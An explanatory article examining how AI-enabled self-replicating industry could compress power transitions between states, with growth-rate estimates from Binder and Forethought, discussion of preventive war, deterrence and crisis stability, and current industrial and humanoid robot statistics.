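# Rapid Growth in Industrial and Military Capacity: Effects on Power Transitions, Arms Races and Deterrence

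## What is a compressed power transition?

In a power transition, a rising state approaches or overtakes a dominant one in strength. Past transitions usually took decades. In *Wealth and Power*, a chapter of *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), the political scientist John Mearsheimer describes how Germany passed France. France was considerably wealthier than Prussia from 1816 until the late 1860s, when Bismarck united Germany around Prussia, but by 1913 Germany was roughly three times as wealthy as France. The two countries fought in 1870 and again in 1914. The United States passed Britain at the end of the nineteenth century without a war between them. The political scientist Jack Levy cites this case in *Preventive War* to show that a declining state does not always attack. Still, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026)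 points out that writers on international relations since Thucydides have treated uneven growth as a cause of war.

A compressed power transition takes months or a few years instead of decades. States have multiplied their armed forces that quickly by mobilising for war, but no state has grown its whole economy fast enough to overtake a much larger rival in a few years. Interest in the possibility comes from forecasts of an industrial explosion, in which physical production grows faster and faster once automated factories can build more automated factories. Those forecasts assume AI that can replace human labour, and such AI does not yet exist.

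### From wealth to armed force

Mearsheimer distinguishes a state's military power, which is the armed force it has, from its latent power, which is the wealth, industry and resources it could turn into armed force but hasn't yet. The encyclopedia entry *Military Power Potential* similarly divides a nation's total ability to produce military power into mobilised and unmobilised parts. To turn latent power into military power, a government has to tax or borrow, order weapons, convert factories, and recruit and train people to use the weapons.

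States turn wealth into military power very unevenly. Mearsheimer's first reason is that they convert different shares of their wealth. Between 1840 and 1860 Britain held close to 70 percent of the wealth of Europe's great powers, and France never held more than 16 percent, yet Britain spent a smaller share of its wealth on defence than any of its rivals. A large army would have been of little use to Britain, which could hardly land one on the Continent. The United States was rich enough by 1850 to count as a great power, but it became one only in 1898, when it began to build forces to match its wealth.

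States also differ in how efficiently they turn wealth into military force, and in which forces they buy. By 1942, Germany and its conquered territories had an economic advantage of more than three to one over the Soviet Union, yet Soviet factories built 24,446 tanks that year and German factories built 9,200. A compressed transition in output might therefore produce a slower transition in armed force, or none. Rivals may be alarmed anyway. American leaders in the 1950s worried about Soviet growth and the Sputnik satellite because they took both as signs of future Soviet military strength.

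Comparing latent power also requires a choice of what to count. Britain and Russia had similar national products for most of the century before 1914, but Russian peasants ate much of what they grew, and Russian industry could not arm the Russian army. Mearsheimer therefore measures latent power by iron and steel production and energy consumption up to 1960, and by national product after that. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) also counts physical output when he estimates how fast an automated economy could grow, because he argues that prices would lose their meaning once machines made nearly everything. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost.

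Mearsheimer argues that a great power needs a large population to fill its armies and produce its wealth. Binder disagrees, arguing that a fully automated state would need no workers in its arms industry and ever fewer soldiers, so a small country could outgun a populous one. If he is right, more states could become great powers than we would expect from history.

### How long overtaking takes

Suppose two economies each grow at a steady rate. Let R be the dominant state's output divided by the rising state's output, let g be the rising state's growth rate, and let h be the dominant state's. The ratio between them shrinks exponentially at the rate g − h, and it reaches one when (g − h) multiplied by the elapsed time equals the natural logarithm of R. So:

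years to overtake = ln(R) / (g − h)

If a rising state has a quarter of its rival's output, R is 4 and ln(4) is about 1.39. If the rising state grows five percentage points a year faster than its rival, it catches up in 1.39 / 0.05, or about 28 years. If its output instead doubles every year, its continuous growth rate is ln(2), or about 0.69. With the rival growing at 3 percent, the gap then closes in 1.39 / 0.66, or about 2 years.

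| Rising state's output at the start | Years to overtake with a 5-point growth lead | Years to overtake if output doubles yearly and the rival grows at 3% |
|---|---|---|
| One half of the rival's | 14 | 1.0 |
| One quarter | 28 | 2.1 |
| One tenth | 46 | 3.5 |

In the slow case, where the rising state grows five percentage points faster than its rival each year, starting with a tenth of the rival's output instead of a quarter delays parity by eighteen years. In the fast case, where the rising state's output doubles every year, the delay is less than a year and a half. Faster growth also shortens the period of rough equality, where theories of power transition place much of the danger. The rising state takes about nine years to go from four-fifths of its rival's output to five-fourths in the slow case, and about eight months in the fast case.

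Whether the gap closes depends on the difference between the growth rates. If the dominant state automates at the same time and reinvests as much, g − h is zero and the gap never closes. But states with the same technology could still grow at different rates. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, suggest that authoritarian states might grow their industrial base faster because they can hold down consumption and reinvest more. Binder estimates that an automated economy would double every 12 months if it reinvested all its output and every 20 months if it reinvested half. On these rough figures, a state that reinvested everything would close a fourfold gap with one that reinvested half in about five years, even though both had the same machines.

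The formula also assumes smooth growth, but military power sometimes jumps. Levy gives the example of the trans-Siberian railway, whose completion was expected to suddenly increase the force Russia could send to East Asia. This prospect contributed to Japan's decision to attack in 1904. He treats nuclear weapons as the clearest example of a threshold at which military power jumps. A state can cross such a threshold while its economy remains far smaller than its rival's.

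### Three routes to a fast rise

Mobilisation, in which a state turns existing factories and workers over to war production, has happened many times. Mearsheimer reports that the United States spent roughly 306 billion dollars fighting the Axis powers from 1941 to 1945, about three times its national product in 1940. The Soviet Union built its 1942 tanks after losing 58 percent of its crude steel capacity and 63 percent of its coal to the German advance. Mobilisation is limited, however, because it draws on latent power and adds little to it. A government that raises the military's share of output from 4 to 40 percent has ten times the resources for weapons, but it can do this only once.

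A state could instead automate its existing industry, which has already happened in part. Industrial robot arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, but Binder explains that they could not see or think, and engineers had to program every motion in advance at great expense. Replacing nearly all the workers in existing plants is still conjecture. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a self-described rough research note from Forethought, a research group that studies the consequences of advanced AI, describes an intermediate step in which AI systems direct human workers in real time and raise physical output perhaps tenfold. That step is conjecture too. Gains of this sort would be large, but they would also end once every plant runs as well and for as many hours as it can.

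Self-replicating manufacturing removes that limit, at least until resources run short. Its more plausible form is a network of factories that together make all the parts and machines needed to build another such network. Forethought thinks a single robot that builds a copy of itself is unlikely. The factories would also make their own robot workers, so growth would compound, whereas today a new factory is of little use without new people to staff it. This growth could be no faster than the von Neumann growth rate, the fastest steady rate at which an economy can expand if it reinvests everything it produces. Binder estimates that at this rate a fully automated economy using American production methods would double roughly every year.

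Nobody has built such a system. Binder writes that current AI is not close to AGI and that the factories and machines needed to automate production do not yet exist. The most recent doubling of the world's robot stock took six years, according to Forethought. Even if AGI arrived immediately, Binder would expect the economy as a whole to take several years to double for the first time, because it would start with few robots and few of the machine tools that make them. The two-year overtaking in the example above starts when the rising state's output is already doubling every year, so the same rise would take longer if counted from the first capable AI.

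### What rivals lose when the rise is fast

A slow transition gives other states time to notice it. With a five-point growth lead, the rising state in the example goes from 25 to 32 percent of its rival's output in the first five years. With yearly doubling, it reaches 49 percent after one year and 94 percent after two. Official statistics would arrive too late to track growth that fast. Binder had to use American industrial accounts for 2017, because the underlying survey runs every five years and the results then take years to assemble. An economy that doubled annually would grow 32-fold between two such surveys. Satellite images and trade records would presumably reveal a building boom much sooner, but rival governments would have to guess its size and purpose.

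They would also have less time to respond. Levy observes that a rapid shift gives a declining state less time to build up its own power, gain allies or seek an accommodation with its rival, and that having fewer alternatives makes a military response more likely. Levy expects a declining state to find allies more easily in a world of several great powers than in a world of two, but prospective allies still need time to agree that the threat is real and then decide who will contribute what. Negotiations with the rising state also take time, and the balance of power may shift again before they finish.

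Institutions adapt even more slowly. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI paper that draws on interviews with senior national security leaders, describes a scenario in which by 2030 AI speeds up progress in undersea sensing tenfold. Before the last of the twelve planned American Columbia-class submarines first deployed, detection science would have moved fifty years past the level once expected at the end of that submarine's life. The scenario concerns research, not factory output, but it illustrates how far ahead navies plan. Pruet and colleagues also argue that a government is less likely to act early if it believes it has time to respond, and that uncertainty about a rival's imminent advantage makes preventive war more attractive.

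The rising state also faces delays. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect on a military depends mainly on how the military assimilates it. Rendall and colleagues report a similar point from sceptics, that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production before they change anything. Crews still have to learn new weapons and commanders have to work out how to use them, unless AI takes over those jobs too. These delays might give rivals back some of the time they lose when the rising state's factories produce weapons faster.

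### Preventive war, deterrence and stability

A preventive war is one that a state starts now because it expects to be weaker later. Germany's military leaders reasoned this way in 1914, when they feared that by 1917 they would no longer be able to win a two-front war against Russia and France. Preemption is striking first because an enemy attack seems imminent. Soviet nuclear plans in the 1960s called for such a strike, just ahead of an expected American one. Levy separates the two by motive. A preemptor does not want war but thinks it has no choice, whereas a state that chooses preventive war wants to fight soon to avoid fighting later on worse terms.

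The speed of a power shift bears most directly on preventive war. In *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War*, Levy hypothesizes that a state's motive for preventive war is stronger the faster it expects to decline militarily, the further behind it expects to fall, and the more likely it thinks a future war is. In a later article, he says only that speed might be important, and he knows of no war for which the preventive motive was sufficient by itself. The two sides could in principle avoid fighting by striking a bargain, but they face a commitment problem, because the rising state cannot bind itself not to demand more once it is stronger.

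Deterrence means discouraging an attack by convincing the attacker that it would lose more than it gained. A state can do this by denial, which persuades the attacker that the attack would fail, or by punishment, which threatens damage in return. Nuclear deterrence relies mainly on punishment, so it requires a secure second strike, which means nuclear forces that can survive an attack and still do unacceptable damage. A paper from the National Institute for Public Policy (2021) describes the resulting Cold War expectation that neither the American nor the Soviet government would have enough reason to use nuclear weapons first if both societies were vulnerable to retaliation.

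Crisis stability means that neither side gains by striking first in a crisis. Missile submarines that an enemy cannot find contribute to it because they could still fire back after a first strike. Arms-race stability means that neither side gains by starting or speeding up a build-up. It was missing in 1962, when the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev authorised a major expansion of long-range forces, apparently in part because he feared that the United States could destroy the ones he had.

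Acton (2013), in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, argues that crisis stability and arms race stability are one phenomenon on different timescales. He defines both narrowly, in terms of the fear that an opponent will use nuclear weapons first. A state with that fear can launch within minutes, raise its alert level within hours or days, redeploy existing weapons over months, or build new ones over years. Very fast manufacturing would shorten the time needed to build new weapons. If a state could produce a new force in weeks, it could do so during a crisis, and its opponent might interpret the production as preparation for an attack. This concern extends to conventional weapons, since Acton counts precise conventional missiles among the things that could threaten an opponent's nuclear forces before launch.

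The most extreme outcome that writers on AI discuss is a decisive strategic advantage, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead large enough for one actor to dominate all others. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) lists an explosion in production capacity as one proposed way to get it. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) require that the holder can secure its preferred outcomes across all levers of power and keep that position indefinitely. They doubt that anyone could reach it, because the holder would have to reduce the harm it expected from retaliation to a level it could accept. Overtaking a rival's economy does not meet that condition, because even a state with ten times its rival's factories would still have to find the rival's submarines and missile launchers or intercept the missiles they fired.

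## How fast could an automated industrial base grow?

A country that doubled its factories today would not double its output, because it would have too few people to staff the new factories. Binder argues that this shortage of workers is why Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce and use most of the rest to replace worn-out equipment.

Factories that made their own robot workers would remove this limit. The economists Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production would by itself greatly raise the growth rate, while automating research alone might not. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* explains that, in standard models, growth would keep accelerating if the machines also helped improve technology, because labour, capital and ideas would expand together. It cautions that bottlenecks missing from these models may also be limiting growth today. All of this depends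 on machines that can replace human labour, which do not yet exist.

The idea of a factory that reproduces itself is much older than modern AI. In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine could in principle build a copy of itself from a stored description. In 1980 a NASA study group sketched a lunar factory, never built, that would start from about 100 tonnes of equipment and reproduce itself in about a year. Recent estimates instead use data on what existing industries consume and produce.

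### The von Neumann growth rate

Von Neumann also showed how to calculate the growth rate named after him. Suppose an economy has only steelworks and machine shops, reinvests everything it makes, and has all its work done by robots that cost nothing. Each steelworks machine makes 20 tonnes of steel a year. Each machine in a machine shop makes two new machines a year, each containing 15 tonnes of steel. A tenth of all machines wear out every year.

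With 1,000 machines, the best division is 600 in steelworks and 400 in machine shops. The steelworks then make 12,000 tonnes of steel a year, which is exactly what the shops need to build 800 machines. Of these, 100 replace worn-out machines and 700 add to the stock, so the economy grows at a rate of 0.7 a year. New machines start work as soon as they are ready, so growth compounds continuously and the stock doubles in ln(2) / 0.7 years, or about one year.

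The same answer comes from two equations. Let s be the yearly output of steel, m the yearly output of machines and g the growth rate:

s = 15m

m = (g + 0.1) × (s/20 + m/2)

The bracket on the right of the second equation is the total stock of machines, with s/20 in steelworks and m/2 in machine shops. New machines have to both expand this stock and replace the machines that wear out. Substituting 15m for s gives 1 = (g + 0.1) × 1.25, so g is 0.7.

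In practice, robots would also take steel and machine time to build. If each machine needs a robot that takes a fifth as much of both as the machine does, growth falls to about 0.57 a year and the doubling time rises to about 15 months. The starting mix of industries matters more. An economy that began with 900 machines in steelworks and 100 in machine shops, and could not move them, would build only 200 machines a year. Allowing for wear, it would grow by about 10 percent a year at first, with most of its steel unused. It would have to put new machines into machine shops for a while before it could reach the maximum rate.

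### Binder's estimate for the United States

Binder (2026), in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, did this calculation with 398 industries instead of two. American input-output tables for 2017 record what each industry bought from every other industry. Companion data record the buildings and equipment that each industry held, how fast they wore out and how many hours plants ran. If x stands for the output of every industry, the calculation finds the one growth rate g at which all of them can expand together:

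x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here Ax is the goods industries use up in production, such as the steel in cars. Dx is the goods that replace worn-out capital, and gBx is the new capital every industry needs to grow at rate g.

Binder kept 2017 production methods, left out foreign trade and assumed at first that the economy reinvests everything. He got comparable rates for other rich countries. He could not find reliable data for China but expected a somewhat higher rate there because Chinese industry uses more labour.

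He then added costs one at a time. The table gives annual growth rates, and each row includes the costs in the rows above it.

| Cost added | Plants run as they do today | Plants run around the clock, with downtime | Plants never stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (free labour) | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Costlier mining and fossil fuels | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
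| Construction and delivery delays | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| Some output consumed | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

The middle column shows what Binder calls emergency utilisation, in which every plant works day and night, as in a wartime mobilisation, and stops only for maintenance, tool changes and cooling. He expects robot factories to fall between this column and the one to its right. With the cost of robots and computing included, output under emergency utilisation grows at a rate of 0.79 a year and doubles in about ten and a half months.

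Robots and computers slow growth so little because they would be cheap compared with the labour they replace. Binder assumes a robot body costs 30,000 dollars, since it needs parts similar to a car's. A robot that worked almost nonstop and replaced labour worth 30 dollars an hour would earn back that cost in six weeks. A server costs about 425,000 dollars, including its share of the data centre, and Binder assumes it could replace more than a hundred workers. If robot bodies cost ten times as much and the work took ten times as much computing, growth at emergency utilisation would fall from 0.79 to 0.46 a year.

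A tenfold test covers only a small part of the uncertainty about computing, because Binder relies on an estimate of how much computing would match a human brain, and the plausible range for that estimate spans four orders of magnitude. In reply to a reader, he accepted that growth could be much slower if computing cost a thousand times more, though he did not expect costs to stay that high for long.

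### Resources, delays and consumption

Rapid growth would push miners into poorer deposits. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* argues that the world lacks enough of the resources it now uses to produce 30 times its present output. Binder replies that mining is only about 1 percent of output, so even large increases in its cost would have little effect on overall growth. By his estimates, an economy ten times larger would need at most 1.4 times as much mining equipment per tonne of iron, and about 3.3 times as much per tonne of copper. Beyond that point, copper gets much harder to extract, because in rock with less than about 0.1 percent copper, the metal is locked inside common minerals and extracting it might take at least a hundred times the energy. Manufacturers could switch to aluminium for most wiring. But Binder's estimates for metals stop at a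 tenfold expansion, so they do not fully answer an objection about a thirtyfold one.

Energy is a bigger problem. Binder calculates that building the capital for an economy four times larger would use up most of the world's oil reserves. Coal is plentiful, but burning that much of it would be disastrous for the climate. At emergency utilisation, an all-electric economy would grow at 0.50 a year with nuclear power, or at 0.45 with solar panels and four hours of battery storage. He has since agreed with a reader that four hours is not enough for a reliable supply, so the solar figure is too high.

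These electric growth rates mean a doubling time of roughly a year and a half, before counting construction delays. The third row of the table is more optimistic because it only doubles the capital cost of mining and fossil fuels, which lowers growth to 0.70. Which figure applies depends partly on politics, since a government racing a rival might choose to burn coal and accept the damage.

Delays matter more as growth gets faster. If a factory takes L years to arrive after an economy has paid for it, the economy will by then have grown by a factor of e^(gL), and the factory will be a smaller share of the total. In an economy with a single industry, the growth rate settles where

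g = k × e^(−gL)

and k is the rate without any delay. If k is 0.8, a delay of half a year reduces growth to about 0.59, and a delay of one year reduces it to about 0.49. A slow project does not by itself fix the doubling time. If a mine takes three years to open, an economy that doubles every year can start many mines at once, although it has to commit the machinery long before it gets any ore.

The table's figures assume an average delay of one month for equipment and six months for buildings. Because builders commit materials gradually, a six-month average delay corresponds to about a year of construction. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, but most factories take one or two years. Binder thinks robot crews working day and night could finish one in three to six months.

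People would also consume some of the output. Binder's last row accounts for this with a standard economic model of how a society trades off consumption now against more later, which gives a doubling time of about 2.2 years at emergency utilisation. He treats this as an illustration, because countries competing for power might reinvest much more than the model implies.

### Changing how factories work

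Engineers chose today's production methods when labour was expensive and borrowing was cheap. With robots, labour would be cheap and machinery would be scarce, so Binder regards an estimate based on 2017 methods as conservative. In a later part of his series, he lets producers choose any method that exists now or that American industry has used since 1947, and estimates a growth rate between 1 and 2 a year, or a doubling every four to eight months.

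Some of the gain comes from leaving out things that firms buy only because they employ people, such as offices, driver's cabs and payroll systems. In his model, with construction delays cut to the shortest that industry has achieved, this alone raises growth from 0.68 to 0.88 a year. Cheaper and less durable equipment would also raise growth. A machine built to last 30 years is a poor investment in an economy that doubles every year, because it will be a negligible part of the stock for most of its life.

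Old methods are useful for a similar reason. A steel mill in 1947 used more workers and less equipment per tonne than a modern mill does. That was a disadvantage when the workers had to be paid, but it would be an advantage if they were robots. If labour were free, American industry could reproduce itself less than half as fast today as it could have in 1947.

The lower end of this range has better support than the upper end. When Binder includes the savings on offices and similar items but keeps the old methods for goods he can compare tonne for tonne, growth reaches 1.12 a year, a doubling time of about seven months. The higher figures also rely on guesses from Claude, an AI model, about how far engineers could cut the cost of each kind of equipment, and no measurements support those guesses. Binder also has not recalculated the cost of resource depletion for the new methods.

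### Why the first doubling takes longer

These rates apply only to an economy that already has the right mix of industries, and no present economy does. In the fastest-growing economy, machinery would make up 17 percent of output, compared with 1.1 percent in the United States today, and primary metals would make up 6.7 percent, compared with 0.6 percent. Today's economy resembles the badly balanced one in the steel example, with too many shops, houses and services and too few machine tools.

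Binder modelled the path from one mix to the other with 71 industries, starting when AI and robots can do every job. He assumed that consumption would not fall below its present level. In his model, machinery and metals production double within months, because current output is small compared with what rapid growth demands and investment goes there first. Utilities, mostly electricity, grow the slowest of the important industries. Power stations need a lot of capital, and energy production is already large relative to what other industries can supply to expand it.

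If plants run around the clock and new capital is productive immediately, the first doubling of utilities output takes 2.4 years. Realistic construction delays and reinvestment rates lengthen this to four or five years. For example, if half of output is reinvested and the average delay is six months, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second takes another 2.3.

The estimate is fairly robust within the model. Reinvesting more than about 70 percent of output does not speed up growth, because the industries that make capital goods cannot physically expand faster. Tearing down houses and shops to reuse their parts would save a few months at most. Even with 30 percent reinvested and a one-year delay, utilities output doubles within seven years.

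A simpler calculation suggests that rapid growth does not require a large initial investment. Suppose investors divert part of national output to build a separate, robot-run industry that reinvests everything it makes. Total output doubles in about five years if they divert 13 percent and in about twelve years if they divert 0.1 percent, because compounding makes up for much of the smaller start.

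These are the fastest feasible paths for a planner who knows the future and begins at once. Real investors would hesitate, and the first automated construction crews would make mistakes. But Binder notes that industry will probably have shifted towards automation before AI can do every job, which would shorten the transition.

Binder does not model weapons production, but his results suggest that arms output might rise before the whole economy does. Weapons need machinery, metals and electronics, and output of at least the first two could expand within months. If a government used those early gains for its armed forces, its economy would grow more slowly afterwards, because machine tools used to make shells would not be making more machine tools. Shortages of explosives, fuel or specialised parts could also limit arms production. Even so, a rival that watched only total output or electricity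 use could miss the start of a military build-up.

### How soon robots could double

In their Forethought note on the industrial explosion, Davidson and Hadshar estimate a similar rate using rougher methods. They expect AI systems to direct human workers at first, then robots to replace those workers in fully automated factories, and eventually very small machines to take over production.

The estimate of a tenfold gain from AI-directed human labour comes from multiplying three guesses. Constant expert advice might make individual workers twice as productive. Firms might become three times as productive if AI ran them as well as people run the best firms today. The number of manual workers might double if office workers who lost their jobs took up manual work. The product is twelve, rounded down to ten.

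This looks optimistic as a forecast of physical output over a year or two. The best firms are productive partly because they have better equipment, which advice can't supply. Ten times the output would also need much more energy and material, and in Binder's model electricity takes several years to double once.

For the next stage, Forethought estimates how fast robots and their factories could multiply if AI labour were abundant but physical technology stayed as it is. One method starts from US manufacturing, which in 2022 produced 2.6 trillion dollars of value with 5.4 trillion dollars of physical capital. If the sector made only more capital, its capital stock could double in about two years. Davidson and Hadshar then assume that the gains from round-the-clock operation outweigh the cost of labour and that better management speeds up growth, and estimate a doubling time of a year or less.

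The other method estimates how soon a humanoid robot could pay for itself. A robot that worked day and night at the pace of a very good worker would produce about $240,000 of value a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. But robot makers would also have to build new factories quickly and recover the cost within a year or two instead of ten, which raises the estimate to between one and two years. Cheap AI labour in design and management might then lower it to about one year.

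Forethought's agreement with Binder is weaker evidence than it looks, because Binder and a colleague suggested the manufacturing method to Davidson and Hadshar. The method also leaves out the capital-intensive mines and power stations that supply manufacturers, whereas Binder's tables include them. Davidson and Hadshar give a doubling time of about one year in their main text, but in one passage of their appendix they conclude that it is "a few years".

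### Whether growth would speed up

With fixed technology, the doubling time stays the same, but it would shrink if robots and factories got cheaper to build as producers gained experience. 80,000 Hours' *How quickly could robots scale up?* (2025) uses solar panels as a guide. Their cost fell by about 20 percent with every doubling of production. At that rate, a thousandfold increase in output would cut the cost of a humanoid robot from $100,000 to about $10,000.

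If the cost falls 20 percent with each doubling, it halves after about three doublings. Forethought reports the same figure for the economy as a whole and expects the robot stock to double between one and five times before its growth rate doubles. Suppose the first three doublings take a year each, the next three half a year each, and the three after that a quarter of a year each. The stock would then grow 512-fold in five and a quarter years, instead of the nine years it would take at one doubling a year.

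This extrapolation could easily be wrong because learning curves measure cost, and cheaper robots do not make concrete set faster or shorten the time needed to build a power station. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that another kind of capital could hold back everything else if it improves more slowly than robots and has no substitute.

Forethought's essay uses animals to suggest how fast a robot population could ultimately double. Rats can double their numbers in about six weeks and fruit flies in days, and both have brains that control fairly complex behaviour. The essay originally called a doubling time of days or weeks an upper bound on speed. A reader objected that engineers might do better than evolution, and one of the essay's authors agreed in a reply that it was wrong to call the figure an upper bound. The fastest possible doubling could also be slower than that of these animals,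 since a fruit fly can't rebuild an industrial economy.

Binder later estimated the limit from energy requirements, since an energy system can't double until it has produced enough energy to build a copy of itself. He considered a solar power system of minimal weight, with panels that last only about a year, and included the energy needed for the factories that make it. Such a system could double in ten days to a month. However, it would need solar cells that nobody yet makes at large scale, and robots or chips might take longer to reproduce than solar panels. Doubling in weeks therefore seems compatible with known physics, but this is little evidence of how fast industry would grow in the first decade after automation.

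### Chips and other scarce parts

Input-output tables average over whole industries, so they can hide a bottleneck in a single product that everyone needs. Chip-making equipment is the most discussed candidate. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* says that chip production probably has the longest delay of the feedback loops through which AI could speed up its own development. Readers of Binder's series asked whether even unlimited spending could double the output of advanced chips every year, given how complex the supply chain is.

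Binder answered that chips make up only a small share of the capital in a fast-growing economy, and that producers could compensate for long lead times by building more capacity. His answer applies better to an economy that has had time to prepare than to one that suddenly needs millions of robots. He admitted that he had not studied the question in detail and that grouping chips into a broader industry category might obscure the problem. Robots might also be able to use older types of chip, which are easier to mass-produce than the most advanced ones.

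Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, found that most robot components are plentiful. The main exception is precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb. A humanoid robot contains 20 to 40 of them, and current world production would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year. But reducers do not need the extreme precision or clean rooms of chip-making, and Denain and Rivière think a surge in demand could raise production 10- to 30-fold by 2030.

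Denain and Rivière also estimate how many humanoid robots the world could make if demand surged at the end of 2027 and people ran the factories without help from the robots. They consider 5 to 10 million a year plausible by the end of 2030. In Binder's model, the total number of robots passes 20 million about four years after full automation. The two estimates are broadly compatible, which suggests that factories could plausibly build robots as fast as his early build-up requires. Neither estimate shows that robots will be able to do the work, and Denain and Rivière note that most humanoids today do little that is useful.

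### Tasks that resist automation

Most economists expect AI to have a much smaller effect. *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, by the growth economists Jones and Tonetti, projects output only 4 percent higher by 2040 and a growth explosion that might become detectable some time after 2100 (cited in Coey 2026, *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*). Jones and Tonetti argue that weak links limit production. If a product needs a hundred tasks and machines do ninety-nine of them almost instantly, the remaining task still determines how much anyone can make.

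Jones and Tonetti find evidence in American history that automation drives growth. They calculate that total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain, would have grown 87 percent less by 2023 if businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950. Machines improved greatly over that period, but using them only for tasks that were already automated would have raised productivity little. The finding also suggests that AI's effect on growth will disappoint for as long as AI cannot do important tasks.

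Binder replies that human services such as babysitting may stay expensive without stopping factories from building factories, and that his calculation covers only physical output. He adds that if a few industrial tasks still needed people, displaced workers could move into them. With one task in twenty left for humans, production could grow twenty-fold before it ran short of workers, which would take a little over four years at one doubling a year.

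The argument about workers moving between jobs is weaker than the arithmetic suggests, because it depends on people learning the remaining tasks quickly. If those tasks include repairing the machines that make advanced chips, for example, millions of former shop assistants would not relieve the shortage for years. Binder expects AI to master the remaining tasks before the shortage becomes serious, but this is a forecast about technology that his tables provide no way to test.

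The two camps' growth forecasts differ more than their views on economics do. Trammell and Korinek, who are also economists, agree that full automation of production would raise growth dramatically. Binder describes the usual low forecasts as an implicit prediction that full automation will not happen, and he concedes that this may be right. A forum user who reposted the interview *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026) commented that Binder's work shows that an industrial explosion is possible but does very little to establish how likely it is. That seems fair, because his growth rates apply only once machines can do the work, and they don't include a date for that.

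### Regulation and demand

Governments could slow an industrial explosion by refusing permits for mines, power lines and factories, or by protecting jobs. Binder accepts that regulation would cause delays but doubts that it could stop the process. If one American state banned robot factories, another could host them and collect the profits, and so could other countries if one country banned them. Even an agreement between the United States and China would fail unless they could also prevent everyone else from getting robots and AI.

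This reply assumes that a permissive country could get the chips, machine tools and AI systems it needs, but other governments might restrict all of these. Even if the reply is right, some places could still face long delays. Differences in growth between countries matter more for a power transition than the world average does. A large state that took five years to approve new power stations could fall well behind a less cautious rival, even if both eventually automated.

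Another objection, raised by a reader of Binder's series, is that nobody would buy so much output. Binder calculates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, so ordinary demand could absorb the first three doublings. But people would need income to buy these goods, and many would have lost their wages to robots.

Government demand does not depend on household income in the same way. Another reader responded to the question about cars that states could use the output for an arms race, which has no natural limit. In Binder's model, military competition would also raise reinvestment, since each state would want to grow faster than its rivals. States that feared a rival could therefore supply the demand that consumers lacked, and much of the output would be weapons.

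## How quickly can states expand factories and arms production today?

The world's factories had about 5 million industrial robots in 2025, 9 percent more than a year earlier, according to *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* by the International Federation of Robotics, a trade body. At that rate the number would double in about eight years. To double it in one year, factories would have to install more than 5 million robots, but in 2025 they installed just over 600,000. The federation expects annual installations to reach 806,000 in 2029.

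| Country | Industrial robots installed in 2025 | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| China | 354,000 | +20% |
| United States | 38,500 | +12% |
| Japan | 36,200 | −19% |
| South Korea | 30,000 | −1% |
| Germany | just under 25,000 | −8% |
| India | 10,500 | +15% |

China installed more robots than all other countries together. Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026) reports that Chinese metal and machinery firms installed 78,700 robots in 2025, 44 percent more than the year before. These industries would matter in an industrial explosion because they have to expand first in Binder's model. However, the federation expects the Chinese robot market as a whole to grow by only 5 to 10 percent a year through 2029.

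*Is China Leading the Robotics Revolution?* (Grant-Chapman, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the materials for a robot arm cost less than half as much in China as in the United States, because Chinese suppliers of motors, sensors and batteries are close by. It also warns that Chinese firms have reason to exaggerate their robot purchases, which local governments subsidise.

Most industrial robots weld, cut, assemble or carry things, and each does a narrow range of tasks. They pay for themselves where the work is repetitive, the surroundings are predictable and the factory makes one product in large volumes. Even in South Korea, which uses robots more intensively than any other country, factories had only about one robot for every eight workers in 2024.

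### Humanoid robots

Humanoid robots are the best-known attempt to build a machine that can take over almost any manual job, and production is rising fast from a very low base. Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) counts more than 22,000 shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026. Two other market research firms put the figure at nearly 25,000 (Gasgoo's *IDC*, 2026) and 19,100 (WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments*, 2026). All three found that shipments had more than tripled in a year.

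Liao (2026), in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*, reports that the head of a Chinese industry body claimed a much higher number, over 40,000 from China alone. The market researchers' figures are safer to use because they roughly agree and because an industry body has an interest in a high count.

Few of these robots do factory work. According to Counterpoint, more than 60 percent went to entertainment, research and the collection of training data, while 13 percent went to manufacturing and 5 percent to warehouses and logistics, together about 4,000 robots in six months. The firm that WAM cites instead puts industrial and commercial uses at over 70 percent of shipments. The two figures may be compatible if "commercial" includes robots that companies rent out to perform at events.

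Forecasts for the rest of the decade are far below what an industrial explosion would require. The same firm expects shipments to reach half a million by 2030. Denain and Rivière thought 5 to 10 million a year was plausible by then, but only if demand surged, and so far it has not. *Chinese humanoid robots dominate the market with thousands shipped a year* (Chan, 2026) quotes an investor in robotics companies who says manufacturers can't move to real mass production because the robots have so few uses.

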